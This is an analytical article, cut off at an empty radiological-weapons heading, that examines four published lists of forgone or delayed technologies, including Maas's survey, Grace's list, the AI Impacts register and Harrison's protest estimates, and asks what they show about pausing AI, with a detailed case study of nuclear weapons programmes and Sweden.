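# Lists of forgone and abandoned technologies, and what they show about pausing AI

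## The claim that technology cannot be held back

Technological inevitability is the view that once a technology becomes possible, somebody will build it, whatever particular governments, firms or scientists decide. Those who hold it tend to regard bans as futile, or even harmful because they leave the technology to the least scrupulous developers. The view now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers want to halt or slow work on the most capable systems and sceptics answer that history offers no precedent. Since 2022, several people, including Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, have tested that answer by listing technologies that people could have pursued but did not. Maas's survey appeared in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

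The idea that technological progress is inevitable has prominent defenders. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, holds that general-purpose technologies spread by default, and the start-up Mechanize has argued along similar lines. But "inevitable" covers several different claims, and a list of abandoned projects may refute one of them without refuting the others.

### The completion conjecture

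In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) carefully formulated this view as the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

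Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, and several technologies may supply the same one. A country that gives up on one design of fast train and builds another has kept the capability, so the dropped design is not a counterexample. Bostrom expects neglected capabilities to be reached eventually, either because researchers find an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The way one pours determines where the piles rise first, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

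The conjecture holds that people will eventually have each important capability, but it sets no upper limit on how long that will take, and Bostrom grants that research funding can bring some capabilities forward relative to others. A delay of three years or three hundred would be consistent with the conjecture. Obtaining a capability also doesn't imply that anyone will use it.

Bostrom also allowed that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort reaches it, or people might be able to develop an important capability but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on such a capability would be a counterexample of the second kind if other research continued. Summaries sometimes omit Bostrom's qualifications. For example, *Technological completion conjecture*, a short entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, extends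 the hypothesis from important and basic capabilities to every capability that the laws of physics allow.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg takes the conjecture to mean only that, in the long run, technology does not depend on its earlier path. His examples show how long that can take. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before anyone flew a helicopter. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough.

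Sandberg is still pessimistic about bans. He finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties have a say. He expects somebody to develop "lightweight" deadly technologies sooner or later. But he thinks timing matters. Fewer people die if a vaccine arrives before the pathogen has spread, so he wants protective technologies to come before dangerous ones. Even someone who firmly believes the conjecture can therefore have a reason to want delay.

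### Competition as a selection pressure

The conjecture does not specify who would insist on building an unwelcome technology. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, proposed a mechanism in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. Under what he calls military–economic adaptationism, economic and military competition confine the development of societies and their technologies to a narrow set of paths.

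Suppose ten states share a region and one of them refuses railways on principle. Its troops arrive late and its goods cost more to move, so over some decades it either becomes weaker than its neighbours or copies them. A century later, every state that survived has railways, even though each government made its own choice and no law of history forced it to build them. Competition acts on the population of societies as natural selection does, and this explanation does not assume that technology has a will or direction of its own.

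Christopher Bertram gave an earlier, Marxist version of the idea in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, arguing that a higher level of technological development raises the chance that a culture or state survives economic and military conflict. He is right to claim only a higher chance. In *No True Scotland*, on his newsletter criticalmaas, Maas points to societies that fell to rivals that lacked their technology, such as the late Bronze Age states attacked by the Sea Peoples. He adds that arguments from competition invite survivorship bias, the error of studying only the winners and crediting their success to whatever they had in common.

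A blunter objection comes from *Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026), which reports that science and technology studies, the academic field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other, has conclusively rejected technological determinism. However, the paper defines determinism as the idea that technology *alone* shapes society, and Dafoe's argument does not depend on that idea. His mechanism works through rivalry between societies, and he allows that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Selection may leave little freedom over centuries and across many competing states, but a ministry, a profession or a single country can have a good deal of it over a few years.

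That concession matters for AI, since selection through actual defeat is slow. The state that refused railways in the example had decades. Foresight speeds up the process, because a government that expects to lose by holding back will build before any rival has beaten it. Maas sets out the resulting case against restraint in his Verfassungsblog essay. An actor who holds back alone leaves the technology to less careful developers. Actors who want to hold back together have to negotiate, monitor and enforce a ban on a technology that moves fast and has both civilian and military uses. The strength of this pressure depends on what the competitors believe about each other and about the gains from winning, which has to be established with evidence in each case.

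### Joy's case for relinquishment

Well before the lists, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that people should decline to build certain things. His essay, published in *Wired* magazine, concerned robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules), which he thought could endanger the human species. He said he became uneasy in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference.

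Joy saw no workable shield against such technologies. He wrote that the remaining option was "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". A contemporary press account, hosted by IATP (the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy), describes the rest of his proposal. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as well as the making of products. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and he looked to strict codes of ethics among scientists to help verify compliance.

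The precedent gives Joy's proposal less support than it needed, because one government gave up one class of weapon, while he was asking researchers everywhere to give up whole lines of research. A code of ethics would also do little to reassure a state that suspected a rival of cheating.

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy within months in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. This is a more modest programme than relinquishment, since steering a field is easier than closing it, but it faces the same difficulty. If nobody can restrain the people determined to build a dangerous technology, it is unclear why those people would submit to oversight.

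### Three claims about inevitability

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about whether people could stop, and that disagreement is hard to settle while "inevitable" stands for three claims at once.

The broadest version of the claim is that someone eventually builds every possible technology. This is false because, as Sandberg notes, the number of potential machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while time and resources are finite. With ten kinds of part and thirty slots to put them in, there are 10<sup>30</sup> arrangements. At a billion arrangements a second, trying them all would take more than thirty trillion years. Sandberg calls the point uninteresting, and he is right that few careful people ever meant to deny it, but it does show that we can conclude little from the fact that a technology has not been built.

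A more serious claim is that someone eventually builds every *valuable* technology. Bostrom's conjecture is similar, but it is about "important basic capabilities" rather than valuable technologies. A case counts against the claim only if the technology was feasible, the people who could have built it could see that it was very valuable, and nobody built it or a substitute. A long record of such cases would make the claim less probable but wouldn't refute it, because someone might still build the technologies next century.

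It is also easy to judge a technology's value in whatever way suits one's argument. Maas observes that when a state turns down a promising technology because of its risks, later readers often assume that it was never viable and that the state would have raced to develop it if it had been. If the only evidence that a technology was worthless is that nobody built it, the argument is circular. The opposite error is to estimate its value from the promises of its promoters, who were trying to raise money.

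The claim that bears most directly on AI is that someone *soon* builds every *decisive* technology, meaning one that would give its holder a military or economic advantage that rivals could not offset. Dafoe's mechanism supports this claim if competitors see the advantage coming. Because the claim has a time limit, history could refute it with a case in which rivals knew a technology was feasible, believed at the time that it would be decisive, and held back for longer than "soon" allows. One would want memoranda, budgets and minutes from those years, since later judgments about what was decisive don't show what rivals believed then. One would also want to define "soon" in years beforehand.

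If the great powers put off building a formidable weapon for fifty years and then built it, that would refute the claim about decisive technologies but not the claim about valuable ones. Useless inventions that nobody made would not be evidence against either claim, however many there were.

Maas's newsletter essay lists the ways determinists discount surprising cases from earlier societies: the technology was frivolous, local materials explain its absence, it was a dead end, or the society was not a true technological civilisation. Any of these explanations may be correct about a given case. But if determinists use them to dismiss every case, no historical evidence could count against their claim. Advocates of restraint run the same risk if they assume that every late or missing technology is one a society chose to forgo.

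### Restraint, delay, abandonment and pause

Maas uses *technological restraint* to mean a decision to indefinitely forgo developing, or at least deploying, a technology that one could pursue. For example, a family exercises restraint if it can afford a garden pool but decides never to have one because small children live next door.

*Delay* means only that a technology arrives later than it could have, whether or not anyone intended it. If a family gets a pool five years late because the builder never called back, the pool was delayed, though nobody chose to go without it. Unintended delay is common in the history of technology. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, seemingly because nobody had noticed the opportunity earlier. According to Maas, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament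 had outlawed them.

*Abandonment* requires that work has begun. A family may start digging a hole and give up because of cost, a technical failure such as striking rock, or concern for the children next door. In the last case, a permanent stop is both abandonment and restraint. The distinction matters for the lists because a cancelled project is evidence that someone stopped, but not that they stopped out of caution.

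A *moratorium* is a halt to a kind of work for a set time or until some condition is met. A town that forbids new pools until the reservoir refills has imposed one. If the town passes no rule but every local builder declines to build pools during the drought, the moratorium is *de facto*.

An *AI pause* is a halt or deliberate slowing of the development of the most capable AI systems, by one developer, one state or many. It can therefore be looser than a moratorium. A single developer that deliberately slows its work has paused in this sense, whatever its competitors do.

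The case for a pause of a few years needs much less support from history than the case for a permanent ban, because a permanent ban has to hold against everyone indefinitely. If a prohibition has a one-in-twenty chance of collapsing in any given year, it has about an 86 per cent chance of lasting three years, about an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. On Bostrom's reasoning, a constant rate overstates the long ban's chances, because the forbidden work gets easier as instruments and general knowledge improve. A lasting ban on an important capability would also have to be an exception to the completion conjecture, while a pause is compatible with it, since development resumes and the capability arrives a little later.

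So an advocate of a short pause needs to overcome only the claim about decisive technologies, and only for as long as the pause lasts. The useful precedents are deliberate delays, preferably ones achieved despite competition. The flying shuttle is not one of them, since the weavers were not trying to wait. Maas raises the possibility of halting AI progress until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can keep the technology under control. Such a pause has no fixed end, and if the evidence never comes, its advocates would need precedents as strong as a ban would.

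## How the lists were compiled and what they contain

Four lists, all compiled between August 2022 and October 2023, offer a starting point for finding deliberate delays. They differ mainly in their criteria for including a case. Maas gathered technologies that arrived late or not at all, for any reason. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for technologies that people held back over safety or ethics. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for cases in which protesters may have made a difference.

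### Maas's "Paths Untaken"

Maas, who did AI governance research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, published his essay on Verfassungsblog on 9 August 2022. He attributes long delays to six causes. Sometimes nobody noticed the opportunity, as with the flying shuttle, or investors misread the law, as with English sawmills. Local taste held back other technologies. Electric cars lost their share of the American market partly, he thinks, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Some governments banned a technology, as Japan's Tokugawa shogunate did with firearms for 250 years. Infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons and the early Soviet intercontinental missiles. Earlier investment could also draw money and attention elsewhere, which may have delayed neural networks by decades while computer hardware suited a rival approach to AI.

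Of these six, only the shogunate's ban is clearly a decision to go without a technology. The electric car may not even fit its own category, since weak batteries would explain its decline at least as well as fashion does.

Maas then gives ten groups of technologies that states or their agencies deliberately left alone or dropped:

- exotic nuclear delivery systems, nuclear-powered cruise missiles and space-based missile defences in the United States
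- weather control programmes of the Vietnam War era
- a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed
- most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered
- "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up
- OGAS, a Soviet computer network that would have been an early internet
- various biological weapons programmes
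- Project Westford, an American plan to keep half a billion copper needles in orbit for radio communication
- French hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft
- the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop "machines that think"

The motives behind these decisions vary widely, and Maas admits that they are hard to establish. Some decision-makers thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Political instability, quarrels between institutions or diplomatic bargaining ended other projects. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases", so by his account most of the list is not evidence of caution.

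The essay draws on a much longer spreadsheet. Maas, commenting online as MMMaas, puts it at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need a good deal of investigation. They include restraint chosen by one actor alone, coordinated among several, or imposed by outsiders. Maas also gave the candidates what he calls subjective ratings for how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do). He called the longlist preliminary and does not seem to have published a later version.

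Maas suspects that his survey undercounts forgone technologies, because it includes only publicly documented cases and because some of these technologies now look as if they were never serious options. He may well be right, but a project that left no records can't serve as a precedent, since nobody can say why it ended.

### Grace's ten entries

Grace published her list on 22 December 2022 as part of a longer argument. She thought people worried about extinction from AI were treating any attempt to slow AI as extreme, and she wanted to show that societies slow technologies all the time. Her list includes technologies that she would guess have substantial economic value, and whose research or uptake looks drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics.

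The ten entries are medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetic technologies (modified foods, gene drives and early recombinant DNA work), weapons, human reproductive technologies such as cloning, recreational drugs, geoengineering, scientific research on people, and work in fields that scientists find distasteful or embarrassing. The last entry is not a particular technology that anyone gave up, so a count of ten is slightly too high.

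A technology can be on her list while in wide use, because slow progress is enough to qualify. Many countries run nuclear power stations, for example, and fracking is an established industry in the United States. In the previous section's terms, the list consists mostly of intended delays, with a few cases of restraint. It is therefore more useful to advocates of a short pause than to advocates of a permanent ban.

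Grace admits that she examined the entries only lightly. She wonders whether chemical weapons are useful at all, says she may have misunderstood European data rules, and notes that she lacked the time to add more examples. She leaves unintended delays off the list. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace mentions this as a sign that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, but she doesn't count it among the ten because nobody was holding penicillin back out of caution. Her rule would exclude Maas's flying shuttle for the same reason.

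### The AI Impacts register

AI Impacts has the strictest written rule for including a case. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case qualifies if an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. For example, a drug company would qualify if it dropped a profitable product because of harm to people who could never sue, but not if it dropped the product because lawsuits would ruin it.

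This rule is awkward to apply to AI, because a developer who stopped because a system might kill everyone, including the developer's own staff, would be responding partly to a danger to itself. The wording is slightly different in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the register that holds the cases. It requires only that the harm not be "imminently" the decision-maker's own, so a danger some years away would meet the requirement.

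The method is to search widely for candidates, pick a promising one, and answer a standard set of questions about it. When the project's page was last edited, in October 2023, the guide containing those questions was still "forthcoming". The register then held three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Each has an entry for the key actors, the value they resisted, the period and the explanation. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, did the investigations, which are much more detailed than anything on the other lists. His study of geoengineering, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates costs and benefits and then examines why large countries have not gone ahead. In May 2026 the wiki index at AI Impacts still showed only these three studies.

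Eleven more cases are on the register as plausible but uninvestigated:

- chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer)
- nanotechnology
- airships
- genetic engineering of humans
- studies that ethics boards or data protection rules prevented
- recreational drug development
- dietary restrictions
- genetically modified organisms (GMOs), in some countries
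- nuclear explosions for construction
- fracking, in some countries
- various weapons, in some countries and periods

Some of these may not meet the rule. Dietary restrictions are hardly a technology, and the register gives no reason to think that people abandoned airships out of concern for others.

AI Impacts keeps a separate short list for actors who passed up an apparent gain for other reasons. It contains the AI winters (periods when funding for AI research collapsed), the slow start of nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War, and Excalibur, an American missile defence project. Maas, however, lists Excalibur among the projects that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. The two compilers therefore appear to disagree about why the project ended, and it is a precedent for caution only if Maas is right. AI Impacts had not investigated the case, and Maas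 gives it only a few words.

AI Impacts also loosened the rule when it described its findings. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, includes actors who merely "showed hesitation or caution", which would cover a drug company running an ordinary safety trial. In the retitled version, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, he concedes that it is unclear who could have captured the value in the three investigated cases, which the strict rule requires one to know.

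### Harrison's protest cases

Charlie Harrison wrote his post of 27 October 2023 during a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance. He was responding to *The Coming Wave*, in which Suleyman asks whether people have ever rejected a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did, and finds that such rejections did not last. Harrison objects that these technologies are a poor comparison for *restraining* AI, even if they are a good one for AI itself. Individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a handful of very large companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China.

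He therefore chose cases using two sets of questions. One covers what drove development: who was building the technology, and what intellectual, strategic, commercial and public value it had. The other covers motives for restraint: whether people perceived present or future risks, whether they thought the risks catastrophic, whether an accident or attack had served as a warning, and whether the public stood to benefit. Public benefit thus appears in both sets. He then coloured each answer green, orange or red according to how closely it resembled the situation of AI. He gives no weights or total, so this is only loosely a scoring system.

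He also required each case to have a protest movement. This left out some that interested him, such as the American supersonic airliner, where technical trouble and cost may have mattered more than the protests. His six subjects were geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and GMOs. He reported spending two to five hours on each (elsewhere in the post, two to four), although he had studied GMOs at greater length for another piece. He also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

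For each outcome Harrison estimated how much the protests mattered:

| Outcome | Effect of protests, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
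| Nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| British emissions policies of 2019 | 40–70 |
| German phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GMOs | 30–50 |

Each range is an estimate of the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. He calls the ranges confidence intervals, but they are based on his own judgement, not a statistical model.

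Harrison originally used a different formula, 100 per cent minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without protests. A commenter pointed out that this wrongly treats an event as certain because it occurred. Suppose a moratorium had a 20 per cent chance without protests and a 50 per cent chance with them, and it then happened. The original formula gives the protests' contribution as 80 percentage points, but they added only 30. The other 50 points are the chance that the moratorium would have failed despite the protests. Harrison accepted the point and said he had made some edits, but it is unclear whether he re-estimated the figures or only redefined them.

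Even the corrected number is easy to mistake for the probability that the protests made the difference, given that the moratorium happened. In the example, that probability is 30 divided by 50, or 60 per cent, assuming that protests never backfire. Readers can't do this calculation with Harrison's ranges, because he reports only the difference between the two probabilities.

If we take the figures at face value, protests played only a small part in the two cases where a state gave up nuclear weapons or a programme to build them. He estimates that they raised the chance of disarmament by at most 15 percentage points in either Sweden or Kazakhstan. Both states did disarm, which counts against the view that states always follow their strategic interests, but most of the explanation must lie in something other than the protests. His highest estimate is for British emissions policy, but it concerns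 targets for a whole economy and not a specific technology that Britain gave up.

### How far the lists overlap

| List | Rule for entry | Number of cases | Depth of study | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maas, Verfassungsblog | Technology came late, stayed unbuilt or lost its backing, for any reason | Six causes of delay and ten groups; about 160 candidates in the longlist | A phrase or a sentence for each case in the essay; subjective ratings in the longlist | Mostly military projects; little in common with the others beyond nuclear and biological weapons |
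| Grace | Valuable by her guess, and much slower than it could be over safety or ethics | Ten entries | From a word or two to a short paragraph each | Nine entries have at least a rough counterpart at AI Impacts |
| AI Impacts | An actor could expect large value and held back over harm to others | Three investigated, eleven plausible, three failures of self-interest | Full studies of three, none of the rest | Contains most of Grace's list and five of Harrison's six subjects |
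| Harrison | Drivers and motives resemble those of AI, and protests may have mattered | Six subjects, eleven estimates | Two to five hours each, more for GMOs | Shares geoengineering, nuclear power, GMOs and weapons with Grace and AI Impacts |

The counts are not comparable because the compilers group cases differently. Maas treats most of 31 nuclear programmes, which means at least sixteen, as one group. Grace puts nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a single entry, while Harrison gives Sweden and Kazakhstan a figure each. Adding the lists together would count some cases several times.

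Nuclear weapons are the only technology that appears on all four lists. The compilers did not work independently, so even this agreement is weaker than it looks. Grace's list and the register come from the same organisation. Harrison thanks Maas for comments, and Harrison's mentor, Luke Kemp, had commented on Maas's essay. A technology may therefore appear on three of the lists because of a single conversation.

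### Newer work and lists of resistance

Nobody seems to have published another general list of forgone technologies since 2023. Papers from 2025 use historical precedents more narrowly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from nuclear weapons alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a few legal and scientific precedents for restricting research, including the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the American export rules that hindered private use of cryptography until 1996. The export rules are a precedent for controlling a technology rather than forgoing it, because the government kept using cryptography while limiting who else could have it.

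The most substantial recent book is Dekeyser's *Techno-negative*, a 240-page history published by University of Minnesota Press in March 2026. The publisher describes its subject as the moments when people rejected new technologies and tried to undo them. The book begins with Archimedes destroying his own war machines, according to the bookshop San Serriffe's description, and GEO's *Why refusing AI is a fight for the soul* mentions medieval monks who banned tools and seventeenth-century weavers who burned looms. These people objected to machines that already existed. A burned loom is good evidence that somebody opposed mechanical weaving, but society still adopted it.

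The AI Resist List, a public database that went online on 20 May 2026, collects current lawsuits, union campaigns, art projects and technical tools aimed at the AI industry (Molnar, 2026, *The World Is Already Resisting AI*). The Distributed AI Research Institute, the group We and AI, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University supported it. Researchers contacted the people behind every initiative they named and, with one exception, obtained consent before publishing. They sorted the entries into four overlapping kinds of action: resisting, refusing, reclaiming and reimagining.

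That database includes acts of resistance whether or not they stop anything. In Chile, residents of Quilicura spent twelve hours answering 25,000 prompts by hand through a website that looked like a chatbot, to make users think about what they were giving up. A Japanese union went to a labour commission to make IBM disclose the data behind AI-assisted wage decisions, and the case ended in an agreement in the union's favour. Nobody gave up a technology in either case. Lists of resistance record effort, whereas lists of forgone technologies record an outcome that can occur without resistance. A list of efforts is more useful for working out how often resistance succeeds, though, because it can include the failures.

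### Four questions to ask of any entry

Because the entry rules are so loose, each case needs checking before anyone relies on it. A useful first check is whether the technology was feasible, given what engineers knew at the time. A working prototype proves that it was, and later success elsewhere is good evidence. Nanotechnology is on the AI Impacts register, but if nobody could have built the machines that Joy feared, it isn't an example of restraint.

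The next step is to establish whether anyone with the means to pursue the technology wanted it. Budgets, orders and patent filings are better evidence of this than a promoter's forecast. Airships were feasible, but it is not clear that anyone with money still wanted them once aeroplanes could carry passengers faster.

The cases also differ in who decided. Millions of separate buyers determined what happened to the electric car, though none of them was deciding whether America should have electric cars. According to AI Impacts, large countries hold back from geoengineering because too little research exists to show that the risks are small, and the research doesn't exist because climate scientists and environmental groups have opposed it. The people who object to the technology are therefore a different group from the governments that would gain from it. This matters for AI because a pause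 that a single company could order requires different precedents from one that needs rival governments to agree.

The last question is what reason they gave for stopping, and whether documents support it. A public statement isn't enough, since a ministry may cite ethics when it has run out of money, and a company may cite cost when it is afraid of protesters. The lead scientist of SPICE attributed its cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent, although more than fifty organisations had signed a letter against the experiment. Minutes and internal memoranda from the time can show which considerations influenced the decision. If there were several, would the project have ended without the safety concern? It probably would have if it was already over budget and behind schedule.

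## Weapons and state projects that were dropped

Most of Maas's entries are military. A state that could have built a weapon, wanted it, and still chose not to would be a counterexample to the objection that governments never pass up a strategic advantage. The national nuclear weapons programmes come closest, since the technology was known to work after 1945. The other entries are weaker evidence. Several projects never worked, or lost their purpose when something better came along. In two cases, Japanese firearms and the copper needles of Project West Ford, people went on to use the technology that the list treats as abandoned.

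### Counting the nuclear programmes

Maas's 31 to 38 nuclear programmes include some that states only considered, which affects the result a good deal. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) gets the lower figure by counting countries that at least explored the possibility of a programme. Ten of the 31 acquired deliverable weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later destroyed its weapons. That leaves 22 without nuclear weapons, so Maas is right that the majority stopped.

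Most states that went beyond exploring nuclear weapons got them. Of the 31 states, 17 launched a programme according to one published summary of Bleek's paper, or 16 according to another, and ten of those got the bomb. About two thirds of the 21 states that never got it had never launched a programme. This weakens the comparison with AI, because a pause would have to interrupt developers who are well past exploring.

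Higher totals depend on looser definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* separates countries that considered nuclear weapons from those with an active programme to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice. The Institute for Science and International Security's map in *Programs that began before 1970 and are still ongoing* names 36 countries, including Norway, Canada and Belgium. The Institute lists some countries under headings for states where only a faction wanted the bomb, and others under *Intentions Were Suspected but No Nuclear Weapons Program has been Identified*, which means they had no known programme to give up.

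Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned large Soviet arsenals to Russia in the mid-1990s, but Our World in Data does not count them as possessors because they never had operational control of the weapons. Including them or not affects popular summaries of how many countries gave up nuclear weapons. According to the publisher's description of Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday*, roughly three times as many countries gave up the weapons or the pursuit of them as kept arsenals. With nine arsenals in the world, that would be about 27 countries. Bleek's count is 22, or 25 with these three added.

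*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) lists periods of work on nuclear weapons, 31 in 27 countries, so readers can see how long the stops lasted. Ten periods ended with a weapon, and two, Iran's second and Syria's, have no end date. Of the 19 that ended without a weapon, four were followed by another attempt. Australia and Iran started again after six years, Taiwan after ten and Yugoslavia after thirteen. Those four stops are poor precedents for a permanent ban, but even six years could be enough for an advocate of a short pause.

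Even a carefully compiled list can include a state that didn't want nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs list a programme in Argentina from 1968 to 1990, yet they find little evidence that it was seeking weapons. In 1973 its government chose a Canadian reactor over a German offer that included the latest enrichment technology. Its secret enrichment plant, revealed in 1983, was working towards 20 per cent enrichment, well short of the 90 per cent that weapons require. NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* nevertheless describes Argentina as having considered nuclear weapons and abandoned its programme.

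### Why the nuclear programmes ended

Most observers at the time expected far more states to build nuclear weapons. Van der Meer (2023) recalls in *Not That Bad* that forecasters in the 1950s and early 1960s predicted 20 to 25 nuclear powers within a few decades, and often named Sweden, West Germany and Japan. Many forecasters failed to distinguish states that could build the bomb from states that wanted it. Van der Meer gives much of the credit for the slower spread to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. He thinks the treaty created a moral taboo, but accepts that cost and technical difficulty also played a part. The treaty can't explain every case, because five of the 19 stops in Monteiro and Debs's table came before 1968.

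In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite mainly credits the United States with creating a political climate in which states held back. The same table only partly supports this, because alliances with the United States were about as common among states that went ahead as among those that stopped. The United States was an ally of the state concerned in nine of the 19 periods that ended without a weapon, and of five of the ten states that succeeded in getting one (Britain, France, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa).

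American pressure may have mattered more than protection. Monteiro and Debs attribute Taiwan's first halt to its nuclear programme, in 1977, to this pressure, and Mehta argues that rewards and sanctions can persuade states to reverse their programmes. Maas's longlist allows for restraint imposed by outsiders, so Taiwan belongs on it, but as a precedent for enforcement rather than voluntary caution. Cases involving military force are even further from restraint, such as Israel's bombing of a Syrian nuclear installation in 2007 and the end of Iraq's programme after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

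South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It destroyed them in 1991 and announced this in March 1993. By then the war in Angola had wound down, Soviet support for Angola was disappearing and white rule was coming to an end. The government gave up a technology it had mastered, but it had also lost most of its reasons for wanting it.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but, according to the coding rules for Jo and Gartzke's proliferation data, began manufacturing weapons only in the late 1980s. It thus waited more than a decade after proving that it could build a bomb, despite having China and Pakistan as rivals. This delay would be a very strong precedent for pausing AI if caution explained it, but Maas himself attributes it to infighting among officials.

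Stopping is also easier for a state that keeps the ability to start again. Nuclear latency is the technical ability to build a bomb without having one. Mattiacci and Jones find that latency makes states more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to reverse course, because a state that can restart easily gives up less by stopping. Levite calls keeping this option open "nuclear hedging".

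### Sweden

Sweden's abandoned plans for nuclear weapons are unusually well documented, partly because its nuclear inspectorate, SKI, wanted the history on record. In 2000 Sweden ratified an agreement giving International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors wider access to its sites and information. SKI published Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), a history of the plans. It added a later report, *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*, to the country's official declaration to show that the work was over.

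*The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) examined the technical preparations and concluded that by 1968 Sweden's programme could have produced weapons within a few years. In the 1950s, Sweden's military leaders wanted nuclear weapons as a way to stop an invasion, since the country was neutral, had no formal ally, and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. When Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, it had been working for more than 20 years on a programme that could supply these weapons.

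The decision to stop came in stages. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and in the late 1950s they postponed the question. Parliament paid for research on protection against nuclear weapons but not for building them, and the researchers interpreted "protection" broadly enough to keep the option of a bomb open. The armed forces also had to pay for aircraft and other conventional weapons from the same budget, and by the mid-1960s they had largely stopped pressing for the bomb.

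Jonter gives several reasons for the outcome, including growing public opposition, American discouragement and stronger international norms against proliferation. Another was that the weapons program conflicted with civilian nuclear power. Sweden had planned to run reactors on its own natural uranium, which would also have given it plutonium free of foreign controls. American reactor technology and enriched fuel were cheaper, but Sweden had to promise to use them only for peaceful purposes. The more it relied on them for electricity, the harder it would be to keep a military option.

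Sweden's motives were therefore mixed, which is compatible with Harrison's estimate that protests added at most 15 percentage points to the chance of this outcome. Sweden may also have had a partial substitute for its own bomb. Monteiro and Debs classify the United States as Sweden's informal ally, because both governments expected and prepared for American help in a war with the Soviet Union. But they date the end of neutral Switzerland's programme to the same year, and find no evidence of similar preparations there. So a small neutral state could stop without an American guarantee.

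Cole's *Atomic Bombast* concludes that politics rather than a lack of technology ended the Swedish programme, which is what an advocate of restraint needs to show. Cole cautions that the final decision, which he dates to 1972, was more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, because Sweden kept the ability to build nuclear weapons. The moratorium has now lasted more than fifty years. Jonter's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019) describes how Sweden went from planning an arsenal to leading the disarmament movement within about a decade.

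### Radiological weapons

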